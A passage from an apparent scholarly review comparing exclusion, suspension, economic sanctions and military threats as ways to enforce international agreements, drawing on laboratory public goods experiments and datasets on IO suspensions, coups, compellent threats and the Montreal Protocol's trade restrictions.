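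Once a threat has passed, a later one can partly replace it. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could expel others only after round 5 of 15. Groups that knew they would also vote after round 10 on punishing the remaining members contributed more in the rounds before that vote.

### Letting the expelled return

Organisations suspend members more often than they expel them permanently, and several experiments imitate this. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) let groups of five choose every five rounds whether to allow exclusion. Excluded players returned when the next five rounds began. Many groups chose to allow exclusion, even when doing so cost every member a fifth of their income, and support grew with experience. Contributions rose partly because low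 contributors were excluded and partly because high contributors kept giving. Groups that chose the rule did slightly better than groups on which the experimenters imposed it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kittel and Neuhofer's *Long- and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* compares irreversible exclusion with exclusion that lasts one round. Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2021) report in *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* that contributions were higher when exclusion was irreversible. Kittel and Neuhofer point out that, in theory, the length should make no difference, because selfish players would not pay to impose either kind. Everybody in these experiments sees what everybody contributed, so the finding is consistent with Ali and Miller's model, in which temporary ostracism has the advantage only while breaches remain private.

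The length of an exclusion also affects how people behave when they return. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, found that players cooperated more after a long exclusion than after a short one, but only if the group had not chosen the length. When the group did choose it, a quicker return limited retaliation, as Solda and Villeval (2018) noted in an earlier draft. In a game run by Baier and colleagues, teams of four divided their tokens between producing and stealing from each other. Players who returned after a round of exclusion stole less than before, but they also voted more often to exclude others, and their teammates were more likely to exclude them again. A state returning from suspension could meet the same distrust, which would make the offer of readmission a weaker incentive to give way.

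### How far states resemble the players

A laboratory fine resembles an economic penalty much more than an attack. Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had fined them, so they could not retaliate against the right person. A fine could take no more than one round's earnings, and players knew beforehand what it would cost to impose. A government considering force has none of these assurances. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether exclusion deters better than force. They are more useful for comparing exclusion with economic penalties, but the figures come from separate experiments with different group sizes and payoffs, so they do not show which is the stronger deterrent.

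The players were also equals. Baier and colleagues came closest to changing this by making two members of each team less productive than the other two, which gave those two more reason to steal. Unequal productivity had no detectable effect on theft, while the possibility of exclusion reduced it. But every member had one vote, nobody had a veto, and no player controlled something the others could not do without. The result therefore does not answer the objection that large states are too important to exclude.

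The experiments also lack a good outside option for expelled players. Only the Brown players had another group to join, and most of them soon stopped contributing there, so they earned about 5 a round. Under the payoff rules, a player gained 8 by free riding once in a fully cooperative group. If the second group had paid 24 or more a round, staying in the first group for another round would have earned a player no more than 8 extra. Many excluded states can do at least this well by trading with someone else. Dannenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Davis and Johnson that withheld something less valuable than group membership. Players could shut free riders out of a chat but not out of the project, and the overall effect on cooperation was small.

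### Tying trade to a public good

Barrett and Dannenberg tested a penalty that states might use, making free trade conditional on contributing to a public good. They also allowed excluded players to retaliate, which Nordhaus had ruled out. Their 600 students played in groups of five for 25 rounds, without being told that the game was about trade or climate. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to free ride. After the first five rounds, groups voted every five rounds on whether to link trade to the public good.

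In the version where trade was worth more, each player earned 22 if everyone contributed. A single free rider earned 25 if the issues were separate and 13 if they were linked. In the version where trade was worth less, each player earned 14 if everyone contributed, and a single free rider earned 17 if the issues were separate and 13 if they were linked. Linkage therefore turned a gain of 3 from free riding into a loss of 9 in the first version and a loss of 1 in the second.

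Contributing in the linked game was also risky. A lone contributor earned 2, far less than by free riding. When trade was valuable, contributing earned more than free riding only if at least three of the other four players also contributed, and when trade was less valuable, all four had to.

Barrett and Dannenberg compared two rules for deciding whether to link the issues. Under one, a single vote linked them for the whole group. Under the other, linkage needed three votes when trade was valuable and four when it was not, and those who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. The table gives contribution rates for the rounds after voting began.

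| Value of trade | Voting rule | Contributions without linkage | Contributions with linkage | Groups linking in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote | 17–42% | 85–94% | 80% |
| High | Binding majority | 32–45% | 98–100% | 95% |
| Low | One vote | 18–23% | 58–72% | 75% |
| Low | Binding majority | 24–27% | 97–100% | 75% |

The near-perfect rates under a binding majority are partly a result of the rules, which forced most members of a linked group to contribute. Groups also chose whether to link, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. The one-vote results are a better test of the penalty. Under that rule, the penalty worked well when trade was valuable, but when trade was worth little, fewer than half the groups managed to cooperate and linking did not significantly raise earnings. In 15 of 18 cases, a group whose attempt had failed either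 kept linking and failing or gave up on linking.

A majority vote without the obligation to contribute did no better than the one-vote rule. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, conclude that linkage needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority. In their experiment, however, the payoffs automatically penalised free riders once a group had linked the issues, so players did not have to decide whether to punish anyone. A government would have to raise its tariffs against a trading partner and then face retaliation.

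## Statistics on states suspended from international organizations

Laboratory groups expelled between 8 and 34 percent of their members, but governments expel one another far less often. The fullest count is in *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), which covers 534 organisations from 1914 to 2022. Of the 488 exits it records, about four in five were voluntary withdrawals. The other 101 were suspensions, a little more than one a year since 1939, when the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

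### How the cases were collected

No central register records suspensions from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched a database of news reports, then the organisations' archives and other secondary sources, as they explain in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026). According to their Good Authority article, *Good to know exiting an international organization*, they included only organisations with at least three members, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. These criteria exclude the UN Human Rights Council, the Paris climate agreement and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The data are therefore a poor guide to arms control between two powers. The dataset also groups the few permanent expulsions with the suspensions.

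Almost 70 percent of the suspensions followed what political scientists call backsliding, such as a coup, a badly flawed election or a sharp loss of democracy or human rights. The violators are often officers who have just overthrown the government that joined the organisation. Officers planning a coup are harder to deter than a government that would bear the losses from suspension itself, because they stand to gain control of the country while most of those losses fall on other people in it.

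Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s until 2013 and then less common until 2022. The decline could mean that the threat of suspension had begun to work, or that members had become less willing to carry it out. The count alone is not enough to tell which, because it leaves out suspensions that governments avoided by behaving well.

### Who escapes suspension

Organisations were less likely to suspend a state that had a large economy, plenty of oil or an alliance with a regional power, which fits the theory that members hesitate to expel anyone they need. They were more likely to suspend a backsliding state if more of their members were democracies. But enforcement was uneven even among democracies. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished*, points to great variation in whether regional organisations responded at all to breaches of democratic norms.

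*Incidences of Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) shows the same unevenness in its count of suspensions by five regional organisations between 1991 and 2014. The African Union (AU) and its predecessor suspended members ten times, the Arab League twice and the Organization of American States once. The European Union (EU) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations suspended none. The Arab League suspended Libya and Syria, both in 2011, for violence against protesters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found these two suspensions surprising because most of the governments that voted for them were autocracies that might one day face similar protests.

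The AU has sometimes suspended members within days of a coup. According to Hardt and Sasley's list of cases, *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations (1991–2014)*, it suspended Mauritania on 4 August 2005 and Niger on 19 February 2010, in each case the day after a coup. Guinea's suspension in December 2008 took six days. An organisation can therefore suspend a member well within the time usually available for a response, although the resulting losses take months or years to build up.

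### What suspension costs a state

To measure the effect of suspension, we would need to know how a suspended country would have fared after its coup if it had not been suspended. A coup frightens investors by itself, and the states that organisations suspend differ from those they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup lowers an index of investor confidence by 10 points in a country without oil and by 4 points in a country with oil, and that suspension has no effect. If organisations suspend eight of ten coup governments without oil but only two of ten with oil, the suspended countries will lose 8.8 points on average and the others 5.2. A simple comparison would then make it look as if suspension had caused the 3.6-point difference.

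Researchers can control for oil by comparing oil producers only with each other. They have more trouble with factors they can't measure, such as how brutal diplomats privately expect a new regime to be. Two-stage models are meant to address this problem. The first stage estimates each state's chance of suspension from what is known about the state and the organisation. If an organisation suspended a state whose estimated chance was low, something unmeasured probably counted against that state. The second stage estimates the effect of suspension while allowing for the part of the decision that the first stage can't explain. Nooruddin's model of economic sanctions takes the same approach.

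The method works best with a factor that makes suspension more likely but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Oil fails this test because investors care about it. The share of democracies in an organisation is a better candidate, but democratic neighbours may cut aid or investment on their own after a coup, which would make suspension look more harmful than it is.

The published estimates are clearest for voluntary withdrawal. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that political risk ratings and investor confidence worsen after a state withdraws. Other countries become less likely to sign treaties with it or to elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But its material losses are limited on average, at least after it leaves an economic organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected this, partly because governments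 choose which organisations to leave and can find substitutes for what they lose.

They describe similar reputational costs for suspension and withdrawal. Other governments and organisations often take either as a sign that the state is going back on its commitments, and risk firms are more likely to downgrade it. A suspended state may suffer larger material losses than one that withdrew, because it did not choose which organisation to leave. Some of the penalty also comes from lenders and investors outside the organisation, and friendly governments cannot block their response once the members have agreed to a suspension.

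Suspension has a weaker record of making governments change course. Almost 80 percent of suspended states eventually returned to the same organisation, but organisations sometimes readmit countries that have not fully met their conditions, so the return rate does not measure how often suspension worked. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in Good Authority that exit alone rarely brings about deep change.

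Other research on what happens after coups gives mixed evidence about outside pressure. *Coups and Democracy* (2013) finds that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 led to durable rule, while most of those since then have led to competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them. That suggests outside pressure can work, but the aid did not come from regional organisations, so it is better evidence for economic sanctions than for exclusion. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* finds that coup leaders tend to move towards elections when outside democracies support them, and towards authoritarian rule when others condemn them. Condemnation may convince the new rulers that they can survive only by repression. Foreign governments may also be condemning coups that were already heading towards authoritarian rule.

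### Do anti-coup clauses prevent coups?

The evidence above concerns states that have already broken the rules. Anti-coup clauses are a better test of deterrence, because the threat exists before anyone attempts a coup and researchers can count attempts whether or not a suspension follows.

Closa Montero, in *Credible Commitments and International Organisations*, explores the idea that governments agree to such a clause so that people in their own country, including the army, would lose more by ending democracy. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, similarly argue that new democracies join organisations because their leaders struggle to convince others that the reforms will last. This complicates the statistics, because the clause will look weaker than it is if the governments most afraid of a coup are the keenest to sign, and stronger than it is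 if stable governments are the keenest.

Africa has provided most of the evidence. The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from its activities, and its predecessor adopted a similar rule in 2000. Coups had been common until then. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) counts at least 214 attempts on the continent since 1960, more than three a year, of which 106 succeeded. The decline in coups became especially pronounced after 2000. Schiel and Powell's *Silent Guns* reported in September 2017 that Africa had gone two years without an attempt.

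*Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) credits the AU with deterring coups. The paper finds a meaningful decline in coup activity, larger than the one associated with the end of the Cold War, and that the AU was no less effective in countries where it was expected to have little leverage.

This last result is hard to interpret. If coup plotters were weighing what their country would lose, the threat should work better against countries with more to lose. The AU's rule may work through something that matters to every new regime, such as recognition by its neighbours, or something else may have been reducing coups across the whole continent. The rule took effect for nearly every African country at about the same time, leaving few others on the continent for comparison. Foreign donors were also making aid more conditional on elections in those years,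 which may explain part of the AU's apparent success.

Coups in Africa then became more frequent again. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, found that 2021 had more successful coups in Africa than any year since 1999, and more attempts than any since 1991. The affected countries had little in common, and some were at peace while others were fighting insurgencies. By December 2025, there had been eleven coups in nine African states since 2020, according to *Coup d'état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025).

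The clause had not changed, so its wording cannot explain both the fall and the rise. Dersso and Shewadeg argue that the AU and regional bodies have inadvertently made coups worthwhile again. For example, the AU did not suspend Chad in 2021, when a group of generals installed the late president's son. Gabon's coup leader took power in August 2023 and won a presidential election in April 2025. The AU readmitted Gabon that same month, although its own democracy charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow. In the numerical example used earlier, a violator would lose 6.8 from a two-year suspension, compared with 36 from permanent expulsion. Outside options have improved too, as the departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from the West African bloc ECOWAS suggests.

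But leniency is only part of the explanation. Of the eight countries that the AU had suspended since 2020, seven were still suspended in December 2025, some after more than three years. Their rulers had evidently decided that they could tolerate suspension. There might have been even more coups without the clause, so the new wave doesn't prove that it deters nobody. The African record supports a modest deterrent effect in the 2000s and early 2010s, though its size is uncertain and it was too weak to prevent the later wave.

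The AU has also enforced its rules selectively. allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising* (2025) describes a study of unconstitutional changes of government between 2001 and 2022, which found 20 coups, six cases in which incumbents manipulated the constitution and four in which they tried to stay on after losing an election. The AU did not suspend Guinea when President Alpha Condé changed the constitution in 2020 and won a third term, but it did when soldiers overthrew him the next year. By punishing coups but tolerating presidents who cling to power, the AU may deter some coups while giving officers a reason to attempt others.

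### Paraguay in 1996 and 2012

In April 1996, Mercosur, the trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991, faced a coup in progress in Paraguay. President Juan Carlos Wasmosy had ordered the army commander, General Lino Oviedo, to step down. Oviedo refused and demanded that Wasmosy resign. Wasmosy took refuge in the US embassy and nearly gave in.

The United States, Brazil and Argentina urged Wasmosy to stay in office, and the other Mercosur members sent envoys to Asunción. They made clear that Paraguay could not expect to keep its place in the bloc under a military government. Within days Oviedo left the army in return for a promise of the defence ministry. Wasmosy withdrew that offer after crowds protested.

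Fearon would call this immediate deterrence, since Oviedo had already made his challenge but had not yet seized power. The threat was more likely to work because Paraguay was a small landlocked country that depended heavily on trade with Argentina and Brazil, so it had a poor outside option, and because Oviedo could still retreat without giving up a presidency he already held. But the United States and the Organization of American States were also pressing him, much of the armed forces did not join him, and Paraguayans were demonstrating in the streets, so nobody can say how much the threat of exclusion contributed. The threat didn't depend on a formal clause, because Mercosur had none at the time. Its presidents issued a declaration on democracy two months later, and in 1998 the members signed a treaty providing for suspension.

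The clearest test of that treaty also came in Paraguay, where it did not prevent the removal of a president. In June 2012 Congress impeached President Fernando Lugo and removed him in little more than a day, while visiting South American foreign ministers warned of the consequences. Congress insisted that it had followed the constitution. Mercosur suspended Paraguay from its meetings but did not restrict trade, and readmitted it after the next scheduled election in 2013. Lugo never regained the presidency. The suspension also benefited the other members by allowing them to admit Venezuela, whose entry the Paraguayan senate had been blocking.

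The two crises differed in more than the threat. In 1996 Oviedo was defying the government with a divided army, whereas in 2012 Congress was nearly unanimous and had a legal argument. Even so, the written rule in 2012 did not make up for a weak penalty. The neighbours' warning had more effect in 1996, when Paraguay seemed to risk its place in the trade bloc, than in 2012, when it lost little more than the right to take part in the bloc's meetings.

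### Refusing entry to the European Union

An organisation can also shut out states that have not yet joined. In 1993 the EU told the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe that they could join only if they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and protection for minorities.

Under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's government harassed the opposition and ignored the constitutional court. In 1997 the European Commission judged that Slovakia was the only applicant to fail the political conditions, and EU leaders left it out of the first group of former communist states invited to negotiate. Mečiar did not change his policies, but the opposition campaigned on the country's isolation, and after the 1998 election it formed a government that met the conditions. Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbours. The pressure worked by giving voters a reason to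 replace the government, which took more than a year. Mečiar had other liabilities, and his party still won the most seats, so the EU's refusal does not fully explain the change of government.

The EU cannot expel a member. It can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after every other member agrees that there has been a serious and persistent breach. When Hungary and Poland weakened their courts in the 2010s, each promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote.

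The unanimity requirement therefore has opposite effects before and after accession. Any member can keep a candidate out, but once the candidate has joined, any other member can protect it from punishment. The benefits of membership may be just as valuable to a country after it joins, but it is then much less likely to lose them.

*Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union* reports that the EU began to use material sanctions against Hungary and Poland in 2021, and offers two explanations for the change. Voters elsewhere had begun to notice the backsliding, which gave mainstream parties an electoral reason to act, and the two governments had begun to disrupt cooperation on other policies. Other members had tolerated the backsliding for years while it mainly harmed Hungarians and Poles. The sanctions withhold funding that the EU reserves for its members, so they are a partial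 form of exclusion. A qualified majority can impose them, so a single ally cannot block them. In December 2022 the member governments used that power to freeze 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's funding.

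## Statistics on military and economic threats

Researchers who study military and economic coercion have collected data on threats as well as penalties, including threats that governments never carried out. But most of these data concern compellence, which limits what we can learn from them about deterrence.

### Military threats that demand a change

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change an existing state of affairs and threatened force if it refused. China's warning in 1950 that American troops should not enter North Korea does not count, because they had not yet done so. If a state seizes an island and then warns its rival to stay away, that warning does not count either, because the state wants to keep things as they are. Sechser left out threats between states already at war but included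 probable bluffs, because the target could not be sure at the time that the threat was a bluff.

A threat counts as a success if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so that threat counts as a failure, even though an American-led coalition later drove Iraq's army out.

| Episodes | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
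| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger had the smaller military budget | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

The effect of a show of force fits the theory of costly signals. Mobilising troops is expensive and makes it embarrassing to back down, so a government that is bluffing is less likely to do it. But governments also mobilise more readily when they care a great deal about a dispute, and in those cases their threats might have worked without mobilisation. In *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, Glick-Unterman (2020) studied American threats and mobilisations since 1970 and found that, beyond a certain point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target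 would give way. The two wars against Iraq suggest that this is because governments save their costliest signals until their threats are already failing and they are preparing to fight.

### Why stronger challengers did worse

Sechser's explanation in *Goliath's Curse* is that a state that gives in to a powerful challenger has to worry about the next demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target would lose 10 by conceding and 15 if attacked, so it should concede. But if conceding would raise the chance of a second, equally large demand by 60 percentage points, the expected loss from conceding would be 16, and the target would do better to refuse. The challenger could still succeed by asking for less or offering something in return. Strong challengers often do neither because they misjudge how much their targets fear for their own reputations.

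*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul and his co-authors, argues that a target will comply only if it believes that it will then escape punishment, and that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so. Exclusion may therefore have an advantage over force, because when an organisation's rules state in advance what a suspended member must do to return, the member has less reason to fear that each concession will bring a new demand.

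Selection could produce the same pattern. Some weak states probably give way to a much stronger one before it issues an ultimatum, so those that do receive one are unusually determined. Each of Sechser's comparisons covers only one factor, so they don't show that military strength makes a given threat less effective.

The American record is also poor, but it rests on few cases. According to Cebul and his co-authors, Art and Cronin found no complete success in 15 prominent attempts at coercion by the United States. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats have become less convincing because using force now requires so little sacrifice from the United States. She counted successes in 55 percent of 11 Cold War cases, but in only 25 percent of eight later ones. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputed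 three of her Cold War successes. If those three are counted as failures, the earlier rate falls to 27 percent and the decline almost disappears.

### Nuclear threats

Challengers with a nuclear advantage rarely made nuclear threats, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well such threats work. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judged that three (30 percent) had succeeded.

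The first success was against Japan in 1945, when President Truman warned of more atomic bombs after the attack on Hiroshima. The second was the American demand in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, although Downes and Glaser think that both sides gained something. The third was in 1969, when the Soviet Union wanted China to return to talks about their border. China did not give way when Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of its nuclear sites, but it did after Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack.

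With so few cases, the rate depends heavily on how one counts. Two of the failures barely qualify as nuclear threats, and without them the rate would be three in eight. Several threats had more than one target, and counting each target separately would make the rate three in sixteen. Sechser's rules would exclude the threat against Japan because it was made during a war. He also counts the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956 as a success, but Downes and Glaser think Britain and France very likely withdrew for other reasons. The United States was putting financial pressure on Britain at the time.

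Downes and Glaser expect nuclear threats to work best when they come as a surprise. A state that enters a crisis knowing that its opponent might make a nuclear threat has already decided to accept that risk. Japan, by contrast, had not known that the weapon existed. The advantage of surprise is lost in agreements, because a treaty states its deterrent in advance. But a state that can foresee the penalty may choose not to violate the treaty at all.

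### Military threats meant to deter

Compellence may be harder than deterrence for several reasons. Schelling thought compellent threats were less believable because the challenger has to make the first move. Others have pointed out that giving in to a compellent threat is more humiliating, that it may invite further demands, and that people try harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. A success rate for compellence may therefore underestimate how well the same threat would deter.

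The best-known data on military deterrence come from 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third threatened to defend the target. By the count mentioned earlier, deterrence succeeded in 34 of them (59 percent). Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. Reciprocity in the defender's diplomacy also helped.

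Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed these data with a model of both sides' decisions. The attacker has to guess the probability *p* that the defender will fight. Suppose the attacker values an unopposed conquest at 10, a war at −20 and doing nothing at 0. An attack then has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one third. A defender that will probably stay out can therefore still deter the attack.

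Signorino and Tarar estimated the values from factors such as the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers and trade, all of which made a difference. Their model correctly predicts more than 96 percent of the attackers' decisions in the crises it was fitted to, which is a weaker test than predicting decisions in new ones. They also found, as earlier work had, that an alliance between the defender and the threatened state was associated with more attacks. They suspect this is a selection effect.

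Fearon illustrates the problem with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, not expecting the United States to object. When President Roosevelt assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, although it was far from certain that he would have gone to war. In 1914 German leaders backed Austria even though they thought from the start that Russia might well fight for Serbia. Russia's mobilisation was a more convincing threat than Roosevelt's fleet, but it failed to deter Germany because Germany had already accepted the risk of war.

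Studies of general deterrence avoid some of this problem by measuring how often states are challenged in the first place. They also bear more directly on whether a standing penalty keeps members from breaking an agreement. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study covering 1816 to 2000. States in alliances with close peacetime military coordination were 23 percent less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than states in alliances with little.

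It is unclear whether the alliances caused the difference. States form alliances when they expect trouble, so allied states may already face more danger than others. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, modelled the decision to form an alliance together with the decision to attack, and concluded that alliances neither deter nor provoke aggression. Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, maintain that defence pacts do deter, and that this finding survives many changes in research design. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyses data from both sides of a similar scholarly dispute and suggests that alliances deter when the opposing states have a recent history of conflict or alliance, but provoke when they do not.

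This evidence suggests that military threats have some deterrent effect, but it does not allow a reliable estimate of the effect's size. It also concerns only attacks on other countries, and a government may find a threat of war more believable as a response to an invasion than as a response to a broken promise about emissions, tariffs or elections.

### How often do economic sanctions work?

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the classic collection of sanctions cases, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this method, sanctions succeeded in about 34 percent of cases.

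Robert Pape rejected most of those successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). The edition he examined listed 40 successes in 115 cases, but he accepted only five, a success rate below 5 percent. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded, and said that six were not really cases of economic sanctions. The evidence on the remaining three was too unclear to classify them.

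Much of this dispute is about when to credit sanctions if a government faces several kinds of pressure. Hufbauer and his colleagues could count a case as a success if sanctions were one of several important causes. Pape credited sanctions only if no other explanation was more convincing. Pape's standard is better for judging whether sanctions can replace force, while the Hufbauer team's is better for judging whether sanctions are worth adding to force.

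Neither count is enough to determine how well threats of sanctions work. In support of his argument about early concessions, Drezner found that many attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, and that these brought significantly larger concessions than attempts in which the sender imposed sanctions.

The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes cases in which the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) describes its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. The sender imposed sanctions in about 60 percent of them. Under a strict definition of success, 27 percent of the cases succeeded, or 40 percent if negotiated settlements also count.

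Newer datasets are less useful for studying threats. The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, cited in *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), covers more than 1,500 cases through 2023, but it records only sanctions that governments imposed. The dataset in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) also leaves out trade restrictions that governments only threatened.

### Why some threats of sanctions succeed

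Walentek and colleagues used TIES to test three explanations for why targets give in. The target may fear the economic cost, it may know the sender well enough to tell that the threat is serious, or it may expect a democratic sender's voters to punish their leader for backing down.

The expected economic cost to the target mattered most. TIES rates this cost as minor, major or severe, based on news reports about the threat. Among 280 cases that ended without sanctions, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. For example, if a threat of minor costs had a 30 percent chance of working, a threat of major costs would have a chance of about 72 percent. Threats also worked more often when the sender had shown strong commitment to earlier sanctions. Both results fit the simple model of deterrence, in which a threat's effect depends on the size of the penalty and the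 chance that others will impose it.

Neither of the other two factors, close diplomatic ties and a democratic sender, made a threat significantly more likely to succeed, but both affected how threats compared with imposed sanctions. Between direct allies, threats worked more often than sanctions, but they lost this advantage as the diplomatic distance between the two states grew.

Allies often have something specific to withhold. Walentek and colleagues cite the United States' 1991 threat to cancel a $10 billion housing loan to Israel unless it froze settlement building in the occupied territories. By their account, the Israeli government eventually gave in. Truman's threat to cut off French military supplies worked similarly. These cases are only suggestive, but they resemble exclusion more than a general trade embargo does.

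Walentek and colleagues cite research by Bapat and Morgan which found that sanctions are more effective when governments run them through an institution. An institution can coordinate the senders and watch for countries that quietly keep trading with the target. But governments may also find it easier to win an institution's support when the target is isolated, which would raise the success rate anyway. In Walentek and colleagues' analysis of threats, having several senders had no significant effect when they measured the target's expected costs from news reports, but it had a large effect when they used the target's dependence on trade with the sender instead.

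### Do sanctions weaken military threats?

Governments often combine economic and military pressure. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) examined more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018 in which the United States used its armed forces to influence another state without going to war. These attempts failed about as often as they succeeded. Success was significantly less likely if sanctions were already in place, and less likely still if the United States imposed them after its military activity had begun. The Stimson Center suggests that sanctions may make the United States look unwilling to fight.

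Selection could also explain this. As an invented example, suppose that sanctions have no effect, that military pressure succeeds in 70 percent of easy disputes and 30 percent of hard ones, and that the United States uses sanctions mostly in hard disputes.

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 7 successes in 10 | 12 successes in 40 | 38% |
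| Without sanctions | 28 successes in 40 | 3 successes in 10 | 62% |

Military pressure succeeds in half of these disputes, as in the Stimson Center's data. Sanctions appear to lower the success rate by 24 percentage points even though they have no effect. Sanctions imposed late would look especially harmful, because governments are more likely to add them when military pressure is failing.

The Stimson Center also found that moving forces into a region from outside significantly raised the chance of success, which makes selection a less complete explanation. If costly measures looked harmful only because governments save them for hard disputes, these deployments should have looked harmful too. This difference fits the view that deployments show resolve and sanctions do not. But the United States may use the two measures at different stages or against different opponents, so the finding is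 weak grounds for keeping economic penalties out of an agreement that also relies on force.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked against suspension

It is tempting to put all these results in one table and look for the highest number.

| Data | What the target had to do | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser's military threats | Give up territory, change a policy or meet another demand | Full compliance | 41% |
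| Downes and Glaser's nuclear threats | Usually withdraw forces or end a conflict | Compliance at least partly because of the threat | 30% |
| The 58 deterrence crises | Refrain from attacking another state | No attack | 59% |
| TIES, strict definition | Change a policy, often on trade | The sender largely gets its way | 27% |
| TIES, broader definition | The same | The same, or a negotiated settlement | 40% |
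| Suspended members of international organisations | Usually restore democratic government | Return to the organisation | Almost 80% |

The demands differ too much for a direct comparison of these threats. About 59 percent of Sechser's episodes involved territory, while more than half of the cases in TIES were about trade. Most suspensions followed a coup or another attack on democracy. Giving up a province, lowering a tariff and holding an election are not equally hard, and a coup leader can even hold an election and stay in power.

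Major powers were the target in only 15 percent of the pairings in Sechser's data, and organisations seldom suspend members with large economies. None of the rates is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a major power broke an agreement.

Definitions of success may matter most. Military threats in Sechser's data and economic coercion in TIES both appear to succeed about 40 percent of the time, but Sechser counts only full compliance, while the TIES figure includes negotiated settlements. The return rate for suspended states is looser still, because it counts readmission rather than compliance. In 1979 Iran refused an American demand to release the hostages from the US embassy in Tehran, but it freed them in 1981. Sechser counts this as a failure because the threat of force had faded by then. A measure based only on whether the dispute eventually ended, like the return rate, would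 count it as a success.

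## Treaties that deny trade to non-members and violators

The effects of exclusion and force are hard to separate when governments use both in the same dispute. Some treaties rely almost entirely on exclusion. Their members agree in advance not to trade certain goods, such as refrigerant gases or parrots, with states that stay out or break the rules, and nobody has proposed going to war to enforce them. Most of the evidence from these treaties is about persuading states to join, but a few cases involve members that broke their obligations.

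### How the ozone trade ban works

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics. Industrialised members first agreed to halve their output and use of the main CFCs by 1998, then agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used little had until 2010 to do the same.

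The ozone layer is a public good, so members of the Montreal Protocol cannot deny its benefits to non-members. They can restrict trade, however, and the negotiators made that the penalty for staying out. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes three levels of restriction on trade with non-members.

| Goods | What the treaty provided | What members did |
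|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) | A ban on trade | Banned imports from 1990 and exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | A list of products, followed by an import ban | Adopted a list that took effect in May 1992, with a ban due within a year |
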